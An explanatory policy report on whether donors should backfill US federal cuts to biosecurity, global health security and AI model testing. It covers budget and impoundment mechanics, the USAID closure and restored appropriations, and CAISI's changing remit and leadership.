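# Should philanthropy backfill government cuts to biosecurity and AI safety programs?

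## What is backfilling, and what choices does a donor face after a cut?

Backfilling is when private donors, usually foundations or wealthy individuals, pay for work that a government has stopped funding. Bridge funding is backfilling for a short, fixed period, in the hope that public money returns or another funder steps in. The United States government pays for much of the world's work against epidemics and biological weapons, and since 2024 it has also tested advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities. Whether to backfill became a pressing question for American foundations after January 2025, when the second Trump administration began to cut foreign aid and public health agencies.

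A donor who looks at a cut program has roughly six options:

- Replace all of the lost money, with no end date. This is realistic only where the program is small next to the donor's budget.
- Bridge the program for a time. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation did this for young scientists when federal research money became uncertain. According to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026), its $2.5 million gift to the University of Washington paid for 16 postdoctoral fellows for 9 to 24 months.
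- Save selected parts. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a smaller science funder, sorted its applicants by need and split $800,000 among 11 scientists whose funding had stopped or stalled.
- Pay for advocacy to restore the public money. Policy research, public education and lawsuits all belong here, though US tax law penalizes private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying.
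- Build something outside government. The new body may still lean on the old payer. Pollard (2026), in *New humanitarian players hit UN sidelines in search of galvanizing force*, described Operation End Starvation, a nonprofit against child malnutrition that started in summer 2026 with a two-year, $100 million commitment from the State Department. The foundation executive behind it expects to need 17 times more every year.
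- Do nothing, and spend the money elsewhere. Funders discuss this openly: Anderson (2026), in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*, reported such talk in November.

Which of these options makes sense depends on the size of the cut, and at least as much on how the program lost its money and what will remain a year later.

### The programs and their private funders

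Biosecurity is work to keep dangerous pathogens from causing mass harm, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or are used as weapons. It includes medical countermeasures, meaning the vaccines, drugs and tests that governments develop or stockpile against an outbreak or attack. Much of the private money for work on the most extreme biological risks comes from donors who worry about global catastrophes, among them Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) and the clients of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* argued that most government spending on health security does not target the worst pandemics, and it recommended two nonprofits, SecureBio and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. These donors were therefore already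 funding work that governments neglected before any cut, and money they spend on backfilling may leave less for that work.

Global health security is work to prevent, detect and contain outbreaks across borders. It is usually a small part of global health aid. Its private funders are mostly big health foundations, and the Gates Foundation gives far more than the others. Threat reduction programs secure or destroy weapons, materials and dangerous pathogens abroad. They began in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s. Few foundations work alongside them, but the Carnegie Corporation of New York has long done so.

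Government AI testing is the newest of the four. In the United States, CAISI, a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is mainly responsible for it. CAISI tests whether AI models can help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. Donors who support AI safety research also pay nonprofits to run similar tests.

### How a program gets its money

Figures about "cuts" come from three stages of the US budget that are easy to confuse. The president first sends Congress a budget request, due by the first Monday in February. It is only a request, though it often influences what follows (Saturno 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*). Twelve pairs of House and Senate subcommittees then draft the spending bills. Once a bill becomes law, the program has an appropriation, which is money Congress has authorized an agency to spend in a given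 fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). If Congress is late, it can pass a continuing resolution to provide interim funding.

After Congress appropriates the money, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it to the agency in portions. The agency commits it by signing grants and contracts, then makes the payments, sometimes in a later year. The executive branch may not spend more or less than Congress appropriated, or spend the money on other purposes, except in limited circumstances (Saturno and Lynch 2022, *The Appropriations Process*).

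Congress's appropriation can differ greatly from the administration's request. For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting basic and applied research by 37 percent, according to an estimate cited by Physics Today, but Congress passed a nearly flat budget in January 2026. NIST now faces a proposed cut as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists an appropriation of $1,847.1 million for fiscal 2026 and a request of $853.9 million for fiscal 2027. A donor who made up the difference when that request came out would have been replacing money that Congress had not yet cut.

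### How a program loses it

The simplest kind of cut is a lower appropriation. It is lawful and public, donors can usually see it coming for months, and it sets funding for a year. Advocates can clearly target the next spending bill. Bridge funding makes sense only if the donor has some reason to think Congress will vote differently next year. Otherwise, the donor's choices are to replace the funding permanently, support a new institution or accept the loss.

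A rescission is the cancellation by law of money already appropriated. The Rescissions Act of 2025, which President Trump signed that July, was the first since 1992 to result from the formal procedure for presidential requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). The president had asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion. A donor faces much the same outlook as after a lower appropriation, since Congress has voted and restoring the money would take a new law. But a rescission can come in the middle of a year, after a program has hired people and signed leases. A few months of private money may then pay for an orderly handover or shutdown, even if nobody expects to save the program.

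Impoundment is less clear-cut because the appropriation remains law while the executive branch withholds or delays the money. *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains that a president who proposes a rescission may hold the funds for 45 days while Congress is in session, and must release them if Congress has not agreed by then. But if the proposal arrives in the last weeks of the fiscal year, the money expires before the 45 days are up. This is called a "pocket rescission", but it is an impoundment because Congress passes no law. PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026) reports that the administration did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025 and nearly $1 billion of mostly domestic spending in September 2026.

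GAO calls pocket rescissions illegal. OMB replies that the 1974 law stops a president from extending a deferral past the end of the fiscal year but sets no such limit on rescissions. The Congressional Research Service explains this argument in a companion paper on the legal dispute. The Supreme Court declined to block the 2025 cancellation. Delays can also reduce spending. *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, by the budget blogger fedbudgetguy, cites a March 2026 report in *Science* that OMB was releasing research money so slowly that the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation might spend much less than Congress had given them.

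Bridge funding fits impoundment best, at least in theory, because the public money legally exists and may still arrive. Replacing it in full would pay a bill the Treasury still owes. Donors could also pay legal costs. At the end of September 2026, a federal judge stopped $56 million for housing services from expiring. But the Supreme Court has suggested that only GAO may be able to sue under the 1974 law, and as of that month GAO had not gone to court. A donor who bridges an impoundment is therefore counting on a court case that may never start.

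Canceled awards differ from other cuts because the agency may keep its appropriation and end only a grant or contract. The administration terminated about 83 percent of the programs of USAID, the foreign aid agency, according to *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026). In January 2026, the health department canceled roughly $2 billion in mental health and addiction grants and announced their reinstatement the next day, according to fedbudgetguy's log. The people who did the work are usually at a university, a nonprofit or a foreign laboratory, so a donor can pay them directly and quickly. A sensible precaution is a clause requiring the gift to be returned or redirected if the federal award is reinstated.

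Dismissed staff pose a harder problem, because an agency can have its full appropriation and nobody left to use it well. A July 2026 commentary, *Making the FDA Great Again Requires Rebuilding America's Scientific Infrastructure*, argues that staff losses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have weakened the surveillance data that drug regulators use to watch for vaccine side effects. A donor cannot return those people to their federal posts. Some agencies have gift authority, a statute that lets them accept private money or services, but a gift does not oblige an agency to rehire anyone. A donor can employ the same experts elsewhere so that they keep their skills, but they will lose their access to government data.

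Finally, an agency's remit (what it is told or permitted to do) can shrink while its budget stays the same. The example in AI is CAISI, which was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration changed its name and priorities. In this case a donor has no budget gap to fill, and can either argue for the old remit or build the missing function somewhere else.

### A year's activity and lasting capacity

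A program's capacity is the staff, laboratories, data, contracts and working relationships that let it operate. This capacity is harder to see than what the program does in a year, which is easy to count. Lapse is the loss of capacity when nobody pays for it.

One example is the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network, which the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. Its 760 laboratories test about 500,000 patient samples a year, according to Swissinfo's *WHO's global lab network faces collapse without new funding*. Dosseh, Bwaka and Masresha (2025), in *The African measles and rubella laboratory network*, studied its West African laboratories over two decades. These laboratories received an average of 513 blood specimens a year between 2004 and 2013 and 11,576 a year between 2014 and 2024, while the number of working laboratories rose only from 17 to 20. Handling those specimens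 and keeping the laboratories working took slow investment in trained technicians, equipment for reading the tests, an annual proficiency exam, and inspectors' visits every three or four years. The laboratories also sent a tenth of their samples to a reference laboratory for retesting.

If the money stops for a year but the technicians stay, the region loses a year of test results and then resumes. If the technicians leave and the accreditations lapse, the next funder has to start by training people. The loss would also extend beyond measles, because the same laboratories can switch to testing for Ebola or avian flu, as former CDC director Tom Frieden pointed out in Michigan Public's *The Global Measles Laboratory is 'under severe threat of collapse'* (2025).

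The CDC had funded the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network since its founding, but stopped in early 2025 as part of the US withdrawal from WHO. WHO officials then put the cost at $8 million a year. The WHO Foundation, a separate charity that raises money for WHO's work, gives the network's global budget as $22 million, so a donor would first have to find out which figure represents the funding gap. In May 2025 the WHO Foundation (2025) appealed for $3.6 million, enough to keep 20 priority laboratories running and support the measles response in 22 high-risk African countries. It raised $2 million that year, half of it from the ELMA Vaccines and Immunization Foundation, according to the WHO Foundation's *Global Measles & Rubella Laboratory Network*. This is bridge funding for selected parts of the network over a fairly short period.

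The network lost expertise as well as money. The CDC had helped train the African technicians, and *Measles and rubella*, a review of diagnostic methods, describes the scheme the CDC started in 2014 to check the quality of the network's molecular tests. A foundation can buy test kits within weeks, but finding another institution to do the work of the CDC's scientists would take much longer.

### Two opposed worries

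Many people in philanthropy doubt that backfilling is wise, and the simplest reason is cost. Foundations and other nonprofits directly supplied about 15 percent of the money for research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in 2023, according to Physics Today, and they cannot replace the federal share. Harvey Fineberg, the retired president of the Moore Foundation, told the magazine that philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs." Foundation support also tends to be temporary. The physicist Mark Raizen, whose own work depends mostly on private money, said that federal agencies renew funding for good work, while foundations lose interest once an idea is proven.

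The political version of the doubt is more serious. If a program keeps running on private money, voters and legislators see no damage, and the officials who cut it can say it never needed public funds. A rescue might then make the next cut easier. A milder objection is that some programs may deserve to end. Defenders of the USAID closure argue that many of the agency's programs were inefficient and that the State Department can manage the remainder better. Mirugwe, who regrets the closure, accepts that foreign aid has long needed scrutiny of its results. A donor who backfills everything overrides the decision to end these programs without examining whether it was right.

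The opposite worry is that help will come too late. Congress can vote to restore an appropriation, but the vote does not bring back a laboratory team that has scattered, a missing year of data, or the trust of a foreign health ministry. Where capacity takes a decade to build and a few months to lose, a small private grant now could save much larger public spending later, and some losses could not be repaired with any amount of later funding. This argument depends only on the harm done by waiting, so a donor can accept it even if they think the government was wrong to leave and private money is a poor long-term answer.

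The harm from waiting for new funding depends on how long a program can run without it. *The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks* (Onywera, Njouom and colleagues, 2026) cites an unpublished rapid assessment of 30 African countries. More than half relied on donors for core laboratory work, and half could not have kept services going for more than three months without outside support. Congress normally takes about eight months to turn a president's budget request into a new appropriation, even when it is on time.

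## What was cut from US biosecurity and global health security, and what came back?

In fiscal 2024 the United States provided $1.25 billion for outbreak work in partner countries, according to *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a fact sheet from the health research organization KFF, last updated in August 2026. This money paid for training epidemiologists, improving laboratories and tightening biosafety in more than 50 countries. The government gave another $100 million to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases, and $250 million to the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for pandemics. Most of the global health budget went to HIV, malaria and the care of mothers and children.

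### The freeze and the closing of USAID

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid. A stop-work order then froze payments even for work already under way and halted outbreak programs along with everything else. KFF reports that many of USAID's partners let staff go. Some projects lost the money for transporting samples or for contact tracers' phone plans.

On February 4 the State Department issued a waiver for "life-saving services". It covered emergency responses to outbreaks of dangerous pathogens such as mpox and H5N1 bird flu, but not the slower work of building laboratories and training people. Even organizations that qualified had trouble getting permission to restart and then getting paid.

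At the end of February 2025, the administration was cutting more than 10,000 foreign aid contracts, including some for programs that the State Department had itself identified as lifesaving, according to Semafor's *Global health funding takes new hits with more USAID cuts* (2025). A list sent to Congress a month later, described in Kates's *The USAID List of Terminated Global Health Awards* (2025), showed that USAID planned to end 5,341 of its more than 6,200 awards, or 86 percent. Those awards held $27.7 billion that the agency had not yet committed, including $7.4 billion in the global health bureau. The State Department took over USAID's remaining programs in July 2025.

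Outbreak work seems to have fared worse than HIV treatment. KFF's *Analysis of USAID's Active and Terminated Awards List* identified 770 global health awards. The administration ended 71 percent of those that included HIV work, 80 percent for malaria and 86 percent for maternal and child health. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, cites an estimate of 90 percent for influenza and other emerging threats.

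These percentages count awards, and they overstate the loss of money. The Center for Global Development, a Washington research group, prefers the estimate that the administration cut 34 percent of USAID's money. Many awards in the government's spending database appeared on neither the canceled list nor the retained list, and this estimate assumes they had finished before the cancellations. If they were still active and the administration canceled them too, the figure is 53 percent.

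Neither count includes staff losses. The number of people at USAID supporting international outbreak response fell from about 50 to six within weeks. Foreign laboratories and health ministries lost the people they used to call, as well as their funding. An early version of KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* reported that the Pentagon's health security programs might also lose up to 75 percent of their staff. The administration also withdrew the government's 2024 health security strategy. In January 2025 it announced that the United States would leave WHO, and it completed the withdrawal a year later.

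### CDC, the preparedness offices and the mRNA contracts

At home, the administration first cut staff. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that layoffs and voluntary departures would shrink its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000. CDC was to lose about 2,400 jobs, but in June the department revoked more than 450 of CDC's layoff notices. In October, during a government shutdown, about 1,300 more CDC employees received notices, and the department withdrew roughly 700 of them within days. The law that ended the shutdown in November reversed the remaining shutdown layoffs but protected those jobs only until the end of January 2026. Any figure for CDC's losses therefore depends heavily on the month it covers.

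Two offices exist mainly to prepare for emergencies. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response runs the national stockpile and pays companies to develop medical countermeasures. In March 2025, HHS announced that it would fold this office into CDC, which was itself shrinking. The other, a White House pandemic office that Congress created in 2022, lost almost all of its staff in 2025. Gerald Parker, the White House's senior biosecurity official, resigned that July. The law that created the pandemic office is still in force. Donors have no canceled grant to replace, and a private group cannot coordinate federal agencies from outside.

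In March 2025 HHS canceled about $11.4 billion in grants left over from the COVID-19 pandemic, which many state and local health departments were using for laboratories and disease surveillance. A federal judge ordered the money restored, but only for the 23 states and the District of Columbia that had sued.

The vaccine cancellations differed from the other cuts because HHS objected to the technology. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus, and manufacturers can redesign it for a new strain within weeks. HHS awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 to develop an mRNA vaccine against pandemic flu, and added $590 million in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office. HHS canceled the award in May 2025, and a spokesman said further investment was "not scientifically or ethically justifiable". The same day, Moderna announced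 results from about 300 healthy adults. Three weeks after the second dose, 98 percent had antibodies at a level that researchers associate with protection.

In August 2025 HHS also began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money should go to other vaccine designs. HHS had already announced a $500 million project on vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses. Many vaccine scientists replied that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 had prevented much severe illness, and that speed matters most when a new flu strain appears. Kennedy's objection has some merit for mild infections, which the COVID-19 vaccines prevented only temporarily, but it is much weaker for a pandemic, when the main aim is to prevent deaths.

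HHS chose to spend its countermeasures money on something else. A donor who takes over a canceled mRNA project, as CEPI later did in part for Moderna's flu trial, is therefore acting against HHS's scientific judgment. Donors can do this for only a few products, because the government itself estimates that countermeasures cost tens of billions of dollars.

### What Congress restored

Congress kept health funding for fiscal 2025 at the previous year's level. The State Department and USAID account for global health received $10.0 billion, of which $700 million was for global health security. In June 2025 the president asked Congress to cancel $900 million of the account. The Senate dropped the $400 million of proposed cuts to HIV programs, and the Rescissions Act canceled the other $500 million in July.

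The administration's fiscal 2026 request called for far deeper cuts. According to KFF's comparison with the existing budget, it would have cut the global health account by 62 percent, to $3.8 billion, and health security within it by 71 percent, to $200 million. The administration also proposed closing CDC's Global Health Center. CDC would have kept its $293 million for detecting and responding to outbreaks abroad but lost all its money for global immunization, including $50 million for measles and other vaccines.

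Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. The law that Trump signed on February 3, 2026 gave the global health account $9.4 billion, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security* (2026). That was a 6 percent cut. The administration had proposed cutting health security by $500 million, but Congress cut it by about $84 million, to $615.6 million. A foundation that had promised in the summer of 2025 to cover the proposed health security cut would have committed roughly six times what Congress cut.

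CDC did better still. Its global health programs kept their $693 million, as KFF's *FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies* (2026) shows. For CDC as a whole, ASPPH, the association of public health schools, lists a proposal of $4.32 billion and an appropriation of $9.15 billion, almost exactly what the agency had before. (The proposal looks even harsher than it was, because some CDC programs would have moved to a new agency.)

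Lawmakers also tried to make the executive branch follow their spending instructions. In earlier years, the amounts for each disease were mostly listed in an explanatory statement accompanying the law. The 2026 law requires the State Department to provide at least the amounts in the accompanying statement. It also calls for contributions to CEPI and the Pandemic Fund at the 2024 level, after the administration canceled or suspended such payments.

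For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $5.1 billion for global health, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. It proposed to merge the separate disease accounts, so health security would have no line of its own. But it asked for level funding of $663.8 million for CDC's Global Health Center, which it had tried to close a year earlier, and gave CDC a key role in replacing the functions of WHO.

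The House committee's bill would provide $8.9 billion. It sets no amount for health security either, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security, Department of State* (2026). It leaves $957.6 million unassigned, of which the State Department may spend up to $461 million on family planning. If the department spent the full $461 million, at most $497 million would remain for health security, well below the 2026 level. If it spent nothing on family planning, health security could in principle get far more than before.

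The House health bill keeps CDC's global programs at $693 million, and the committee tells CDC to prioritize its existing overseas staff and report how many remain, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services* (2026). The Senate committee released its versions in November, several weeks after the fiscal year had begun, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). Donors and advocates who want a fixed sum for health security could still influence a bill at that point.

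The table combines these figures with what is known about spending. Its last column has gaps because KFF's and ASPPH's budget summaries track what Congress provides, not what agencies pay out.

| Program | Fiscal year | Administration's proposal | Appropriation | Spent or held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department and USAID global health account | 2025 | Cancel $900 million (June 2025) | $10.0 billion, less $500 million canceled in July 2025 | $1.35 billion still held for USAID closeout costs in August 2026 |
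| | 2026 | $3.8 billion | $9.4 billion | More than $500 million of global health money marked "unallocated" in June 2026 |
| | 2027 | $5.1 billion | House committee bill: $8.9 billion | Year began October 1, 2026 |
| Health security within that account | 2025 | – | $700 million | About $650 million released for Ebola and other health security work by August 2026 |
| | 2026 | $200 million | $615.6 million | – |
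| | 2027 | No separate amount | House committee bill: no separate amount | Year began October 1, 2026 |
| CDC global health programs | 2025 | – | $693 million | – |
| | 2026 | Close the Global Health Center; keep $293 million for outbreak detection and response | $693 million | – |
| | 2027 | $664 million, plus an unstated sum for malaria and parasitic diseases | House committee bill: $693 million | Year began October 1, 2026 |
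| CDC as a whole | 2025 | – | $9.17 billion | – |
| | 2026 | $4.32 billion | $9.15 billion | – |

Rachel Bonnifield, who studies global health funding at the Center for Global Development, has pointed out that much of the aid money was restored. This is true of appropriations, and many accounts of the "collapse" of American aid omit it. KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* (2026) puts total global health funding for fiscal 2026 at $11.3 billion, down from a peak of $12.9 billion in 2023. Health security received $1.1 billion across all agencies, or 10 percent of the total, up from 3 percent in 2017.

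### Money that agencies did not spend

An appropriation helps a laboratory only once an agency has obligated the money by signing a grant or contract. The record on obligations is much worse than the record on appropriations, though also more disputed.

For a while, payments on old commitments hid a slowdown in new funding. By the summer of 2025, payments from the global health account had reached about $6.5 billion for the year, according to the Center for Global Development, but the government was signing few new agreements. *24 weeks, $4.7 billion spent* (Miolene and Tamonan, 2025) reports that the State Department obligated only about $500 million in new foreign aid of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025. The pace picked up late in the year as the first new health agreements began.

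It then seems to have slowed again. ProPublica's *'A huge grab of power'* (2026) reported an analysis by Aid on the Hill, an advocacy group founded by former USAID employees. The group found that by the end of March 2026, the administration had obligated $190 million of more than $9 billion in global health money. The $190 million was 5 percent of the average for the same period in the five years before Trump returned. The State Department rejected the figures and said it had "approved and implemented spending" of more than $7.5 billion, but would not explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that a department can approve a five-year agreement with a foreign government long before it obligates money for a particular clinic or laboratory.

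Two mechanisms held the money back. In the simpler one, OMB marked funds "unallocated", so the State Department could not spend them without further OMB approval. More than $500 million in global health money had this label in June 2026. OMB had also applied it to most humanitarian aid, but released all of that aid by June 11.

The second mechanism was a reserve for the cost of closing USAID. In April 2026 OMB told Congress that it was setting aside up to $19 billion for severance, unpaid invoices and settlements with organizations whose awards the government had terminated, though it expected the final bill to be "substantially" smaller. Most of this was left over from earlier years, but about $2 billion was global health money that Congress had appropriated for fiscal 2025 and that would expire on September 30, 2026.

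Partners In Health's *Congress Funded Global Health* traces this $2 billion through OMB records. The nonprofit, which runs clinics in poor countries, opposes the policy, but its account can be checked against public documents. In May 2026 news broke of a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had been building for months before the United States noticed it. In June OMB moved about $547 million out of the closeout account and back to global health activities. By August it had redirected about $650 million to Ebola and other health security work. Partners In Health's sources described this as part of an effort to bring health security funding back to roughly $700 million, the amount Congress had set for 2025.

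Outbreak programs thus recovered much of their 2025 money, about a year late and because of an emergency. Other health programs did not, and about $1.35 billion stayed in the closeout account. In late August, more than 100 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and OMB director Russell Vought to demand its release. They said that more than $3 billion in global health money was about to expire (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). That total included the $1.35 billion and another $1.9 billion that the State Department had not yet committed to specific awards, though it had told Congress how it would use nearly all of it.

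Two days before the deadline, *Congress allocated $1.3 billion that the trump administration hasn't spent* (Tanis, 2026) reported that more than $1 billion was still unspent. That is close to the amount OMB had been holding, which suggests that the State Department obligated most of the rest in September. On October 2, *Global Health Watch* (Hull, 2026) noted that what would happen to the remaining money was still uncertain when the fiscal year ended.

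The State Department told ProPublica in June that it was not withholding any money available to it. This may be literally true, since the department could not spend money that OMB had not released. A health ministry may therefore be listed as funded in the federal budget and as a partner in an agreement while its laboratory has received nothing for a year. Donors who checked only the appropriation would miss this gap. But if they looked only at the laboratory, they might pay for something for which OMB then releases money in an emergency, as it did for Ebola.

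### The America First agreements

The money still being paid out increasingly follows the America First Global Health Strategy, which the State Department published in September 2025. USAID had mostly paid nonprofits and contractors to run programs. Under the new strategy, the United States negotiates a multiyear agreement with each government, often sends it money directly, and expects most countries to pay for everything themselves by the time the agreement ends.

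*Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 35 countries had signed agreements by September 2026. Uganda's, for example, covers $2.3 billion over five years. The Bush Center's *Global Health Update* (2026) reports that partner governments had promised $7.5 billion of their own money across all the agreements by June 2026.

Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused the American terms, mainly because the United States demanded sensitive health data. Zambia has struggled to find terms it can accept. Civil society groups in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have challenged signed agreements in court. Congo and Guinea also signed deals that give the United States favorable access to their minerals. South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country, gets no further aid because of the administration's political disputes with its government.

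The data dispute directly affects outbreak work because early warning depends on countries quickly sharing information about unusual cases. Governments have reasons to hesitate, because announcing an outbreak can reduce trade and tourism, and patient databases can leak. A government that feels pushed into an agreement may share less than it requires. If the government refuses the agreement altogether, the United States loses both the program and the data in a region where it also no longer works through WHO.

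KFF found that every agreement signed by August 2026 included health security. The strategy aims to detect outbreaks with epidemic potential within seven days and to mobilize a response within 72 hours of detection. These targets are useful because outsiders can check them afterward, but the funding for them is harder to determine. Bass notes in *By-disease investment trends for the first 15 American global health agreements* that the agreements contain no separate amounts for each disease. Other documents do contain such amounts, but outsiders have had to work mostly from the State Department's press releases. In June 2026 ProPublica reported that officials were still settling the details of the programs and that money had yet to flow.

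A foundation that wants to support a laboratory in one of these countries therefore can't be sure whether the agreement already covers the laboratory's costs, will cover them from next year, or leaves them to a government that has promised to pay but may not. The country's health ministry is more likely to know than anyone in Washington.

### The case for the cuts, and the reply

The administration argues first that health programs waste money. Rubio introduced the strategy as an answer to "inefficient and wasteful" health programs, and the White House promises in its fiscal 2027 budget to "root out fraud and abuse". Second, it argues that aid creates dependence, because governments that rely on American money for basic health care have less reason to pay for it themselves, and American contractors may run programs alongside the national health system instead of strengthening it. Third, it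 argues that other countries should contribute their fair share to global needs.

Critics have a good answer on waste, at least for the closing of USAID. Ending binding contracts costs money, and United to Beat Malaria, a campaign group that wants the funds released, accepts that the government owes outstanding payments and settlement fees on the terminated awards. But the administration has not explained why it needs to hold so much. Senator Jeanne Shaheen says actual closeout costs have been only a fraction of $19 billion, and Partners In Health says nearly all the terminated awards have already closed.

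The new channels don't obviously provide better oversight, either. With few staff left to manage humanitarian grants, the State Department sent $3.8 billion to a small United Nations coordinating office. ProPublica reviewed the agreement and found that it does not let the United States audit the money independently, although the UN agreed to try out stronger internal checks. Some of the governments that will receive health money directly have had serious corruption scandals.

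The dependence argument is stronger. Many people who opposed the closure of USAID also wanted national governments to take over more of the cost, and the $7.5 billion in promised co-investment would be an achievement if it arrives. Critics object mainly to the speed. Emily Bass, who also consults for Physicians for Human Rights, told Cullinan that after a year of the new policy "services are weaker than they were". A finance ministry needs several budget cycles to take on thousands of health workers, and the 2025 freeze came without notice.

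Both sides have limited evidence about outbreak programs in particular. KFF reports that between 2018 and 2023 the partner countries improved in 9 of 15 technical areas of preparedness and came to respond to outbreaks faster on average. This is evidence against the claim that the money achieved nothing. It does not show how much of the improvement the American programs caused, because almost every country was spending more on laboratories and surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

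The fairness argument is also weaker for outbreak work than for routine care. Most of the benefit of Uganda's spending on its own HIV clinics goes to Ugandans, but much of the benefit of a laboratory that catches Ebola a week earlier goes to other countries, including the United States. Uganda therefore has good reason to spend less on that laboratory than the world would want. This is implicit in the strategy's commitment to contain outbreaks at their source. But the plan to move most countries to full self-reliance within about five years leaves open who will pay for that work afterward.

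## What did the federal AI safety institute lose?

Outbreak programs lost money, and Congress later voted to restore much of it. CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, has kept its small budget over the same two years, and the administration has asked Congress to more than double it in fiscal 2027. But CAISI has lost two directors. In 2026 the White House removed one after four days, and the next resigned within months. Since June, officials have kept most of the center's test results from the public, and some of its staff now answer informally to the White House.

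### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, which mostly works on measurement science and technical standards. The institute had no power over AI companies, but leading developers voluntarily shared details of their models. It tested those models and wrote guidance on testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group the institute formed in November 2024 to work on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks from advanced models. The group included the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories, which gave the institute access to specialists a small office could hardly have hired itself.

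The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month, news outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss hundreds of employees still on probation. Because the institute was barely a year old, the dismissals could have removed most of its staff.

The institute seems to have kept much of its technical team. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 81 positions for AI work in fiscal 2025 and 93 in fiscal 2026, while positions in the agency's main research account fell from 2,675 to 2,450. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, was still the institute's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But the position counts cover all of NIST's AI work, so they could hide a lot of turnover at the institute.

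In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he wanted the center to help American companies innovate. In its AI Action Plan a month later, the White House told CAISI to study whether Chinese models censor their answers or repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish its findings where appropriate. In its 2027 budget request, NIST justifies more money for CAISI partly by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance" over foreign competitors.

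For donors who worry mainly about catastrophes, the institute lost less in the 2025 change than its new name suggests. CAISI kept testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and by May 2026 its interagency group had members from more than ten agencies. But CAISI is also supposed to promote American AI, which gives it a conflict of interest when an American model does badly in a test.

### A center without a permanent director

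In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became head of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July.

Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation quotes a Commerce Department official saying Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had ousted both men and asked Lutnick to explain. The department's account may well be right about Fall, but it does not explain why Burns had to leave.

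NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the center's acting head since July. The Commerce Department then expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The center still had none in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Raman had led NIST for only three weeks when Fall resigned. NIST has about 2,700 positions, and the administration wants to cut its budget by more than half.

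### Fewer published results

In early May 2026 CAISI's position looked fairly strong. It had just published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

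On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It told the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

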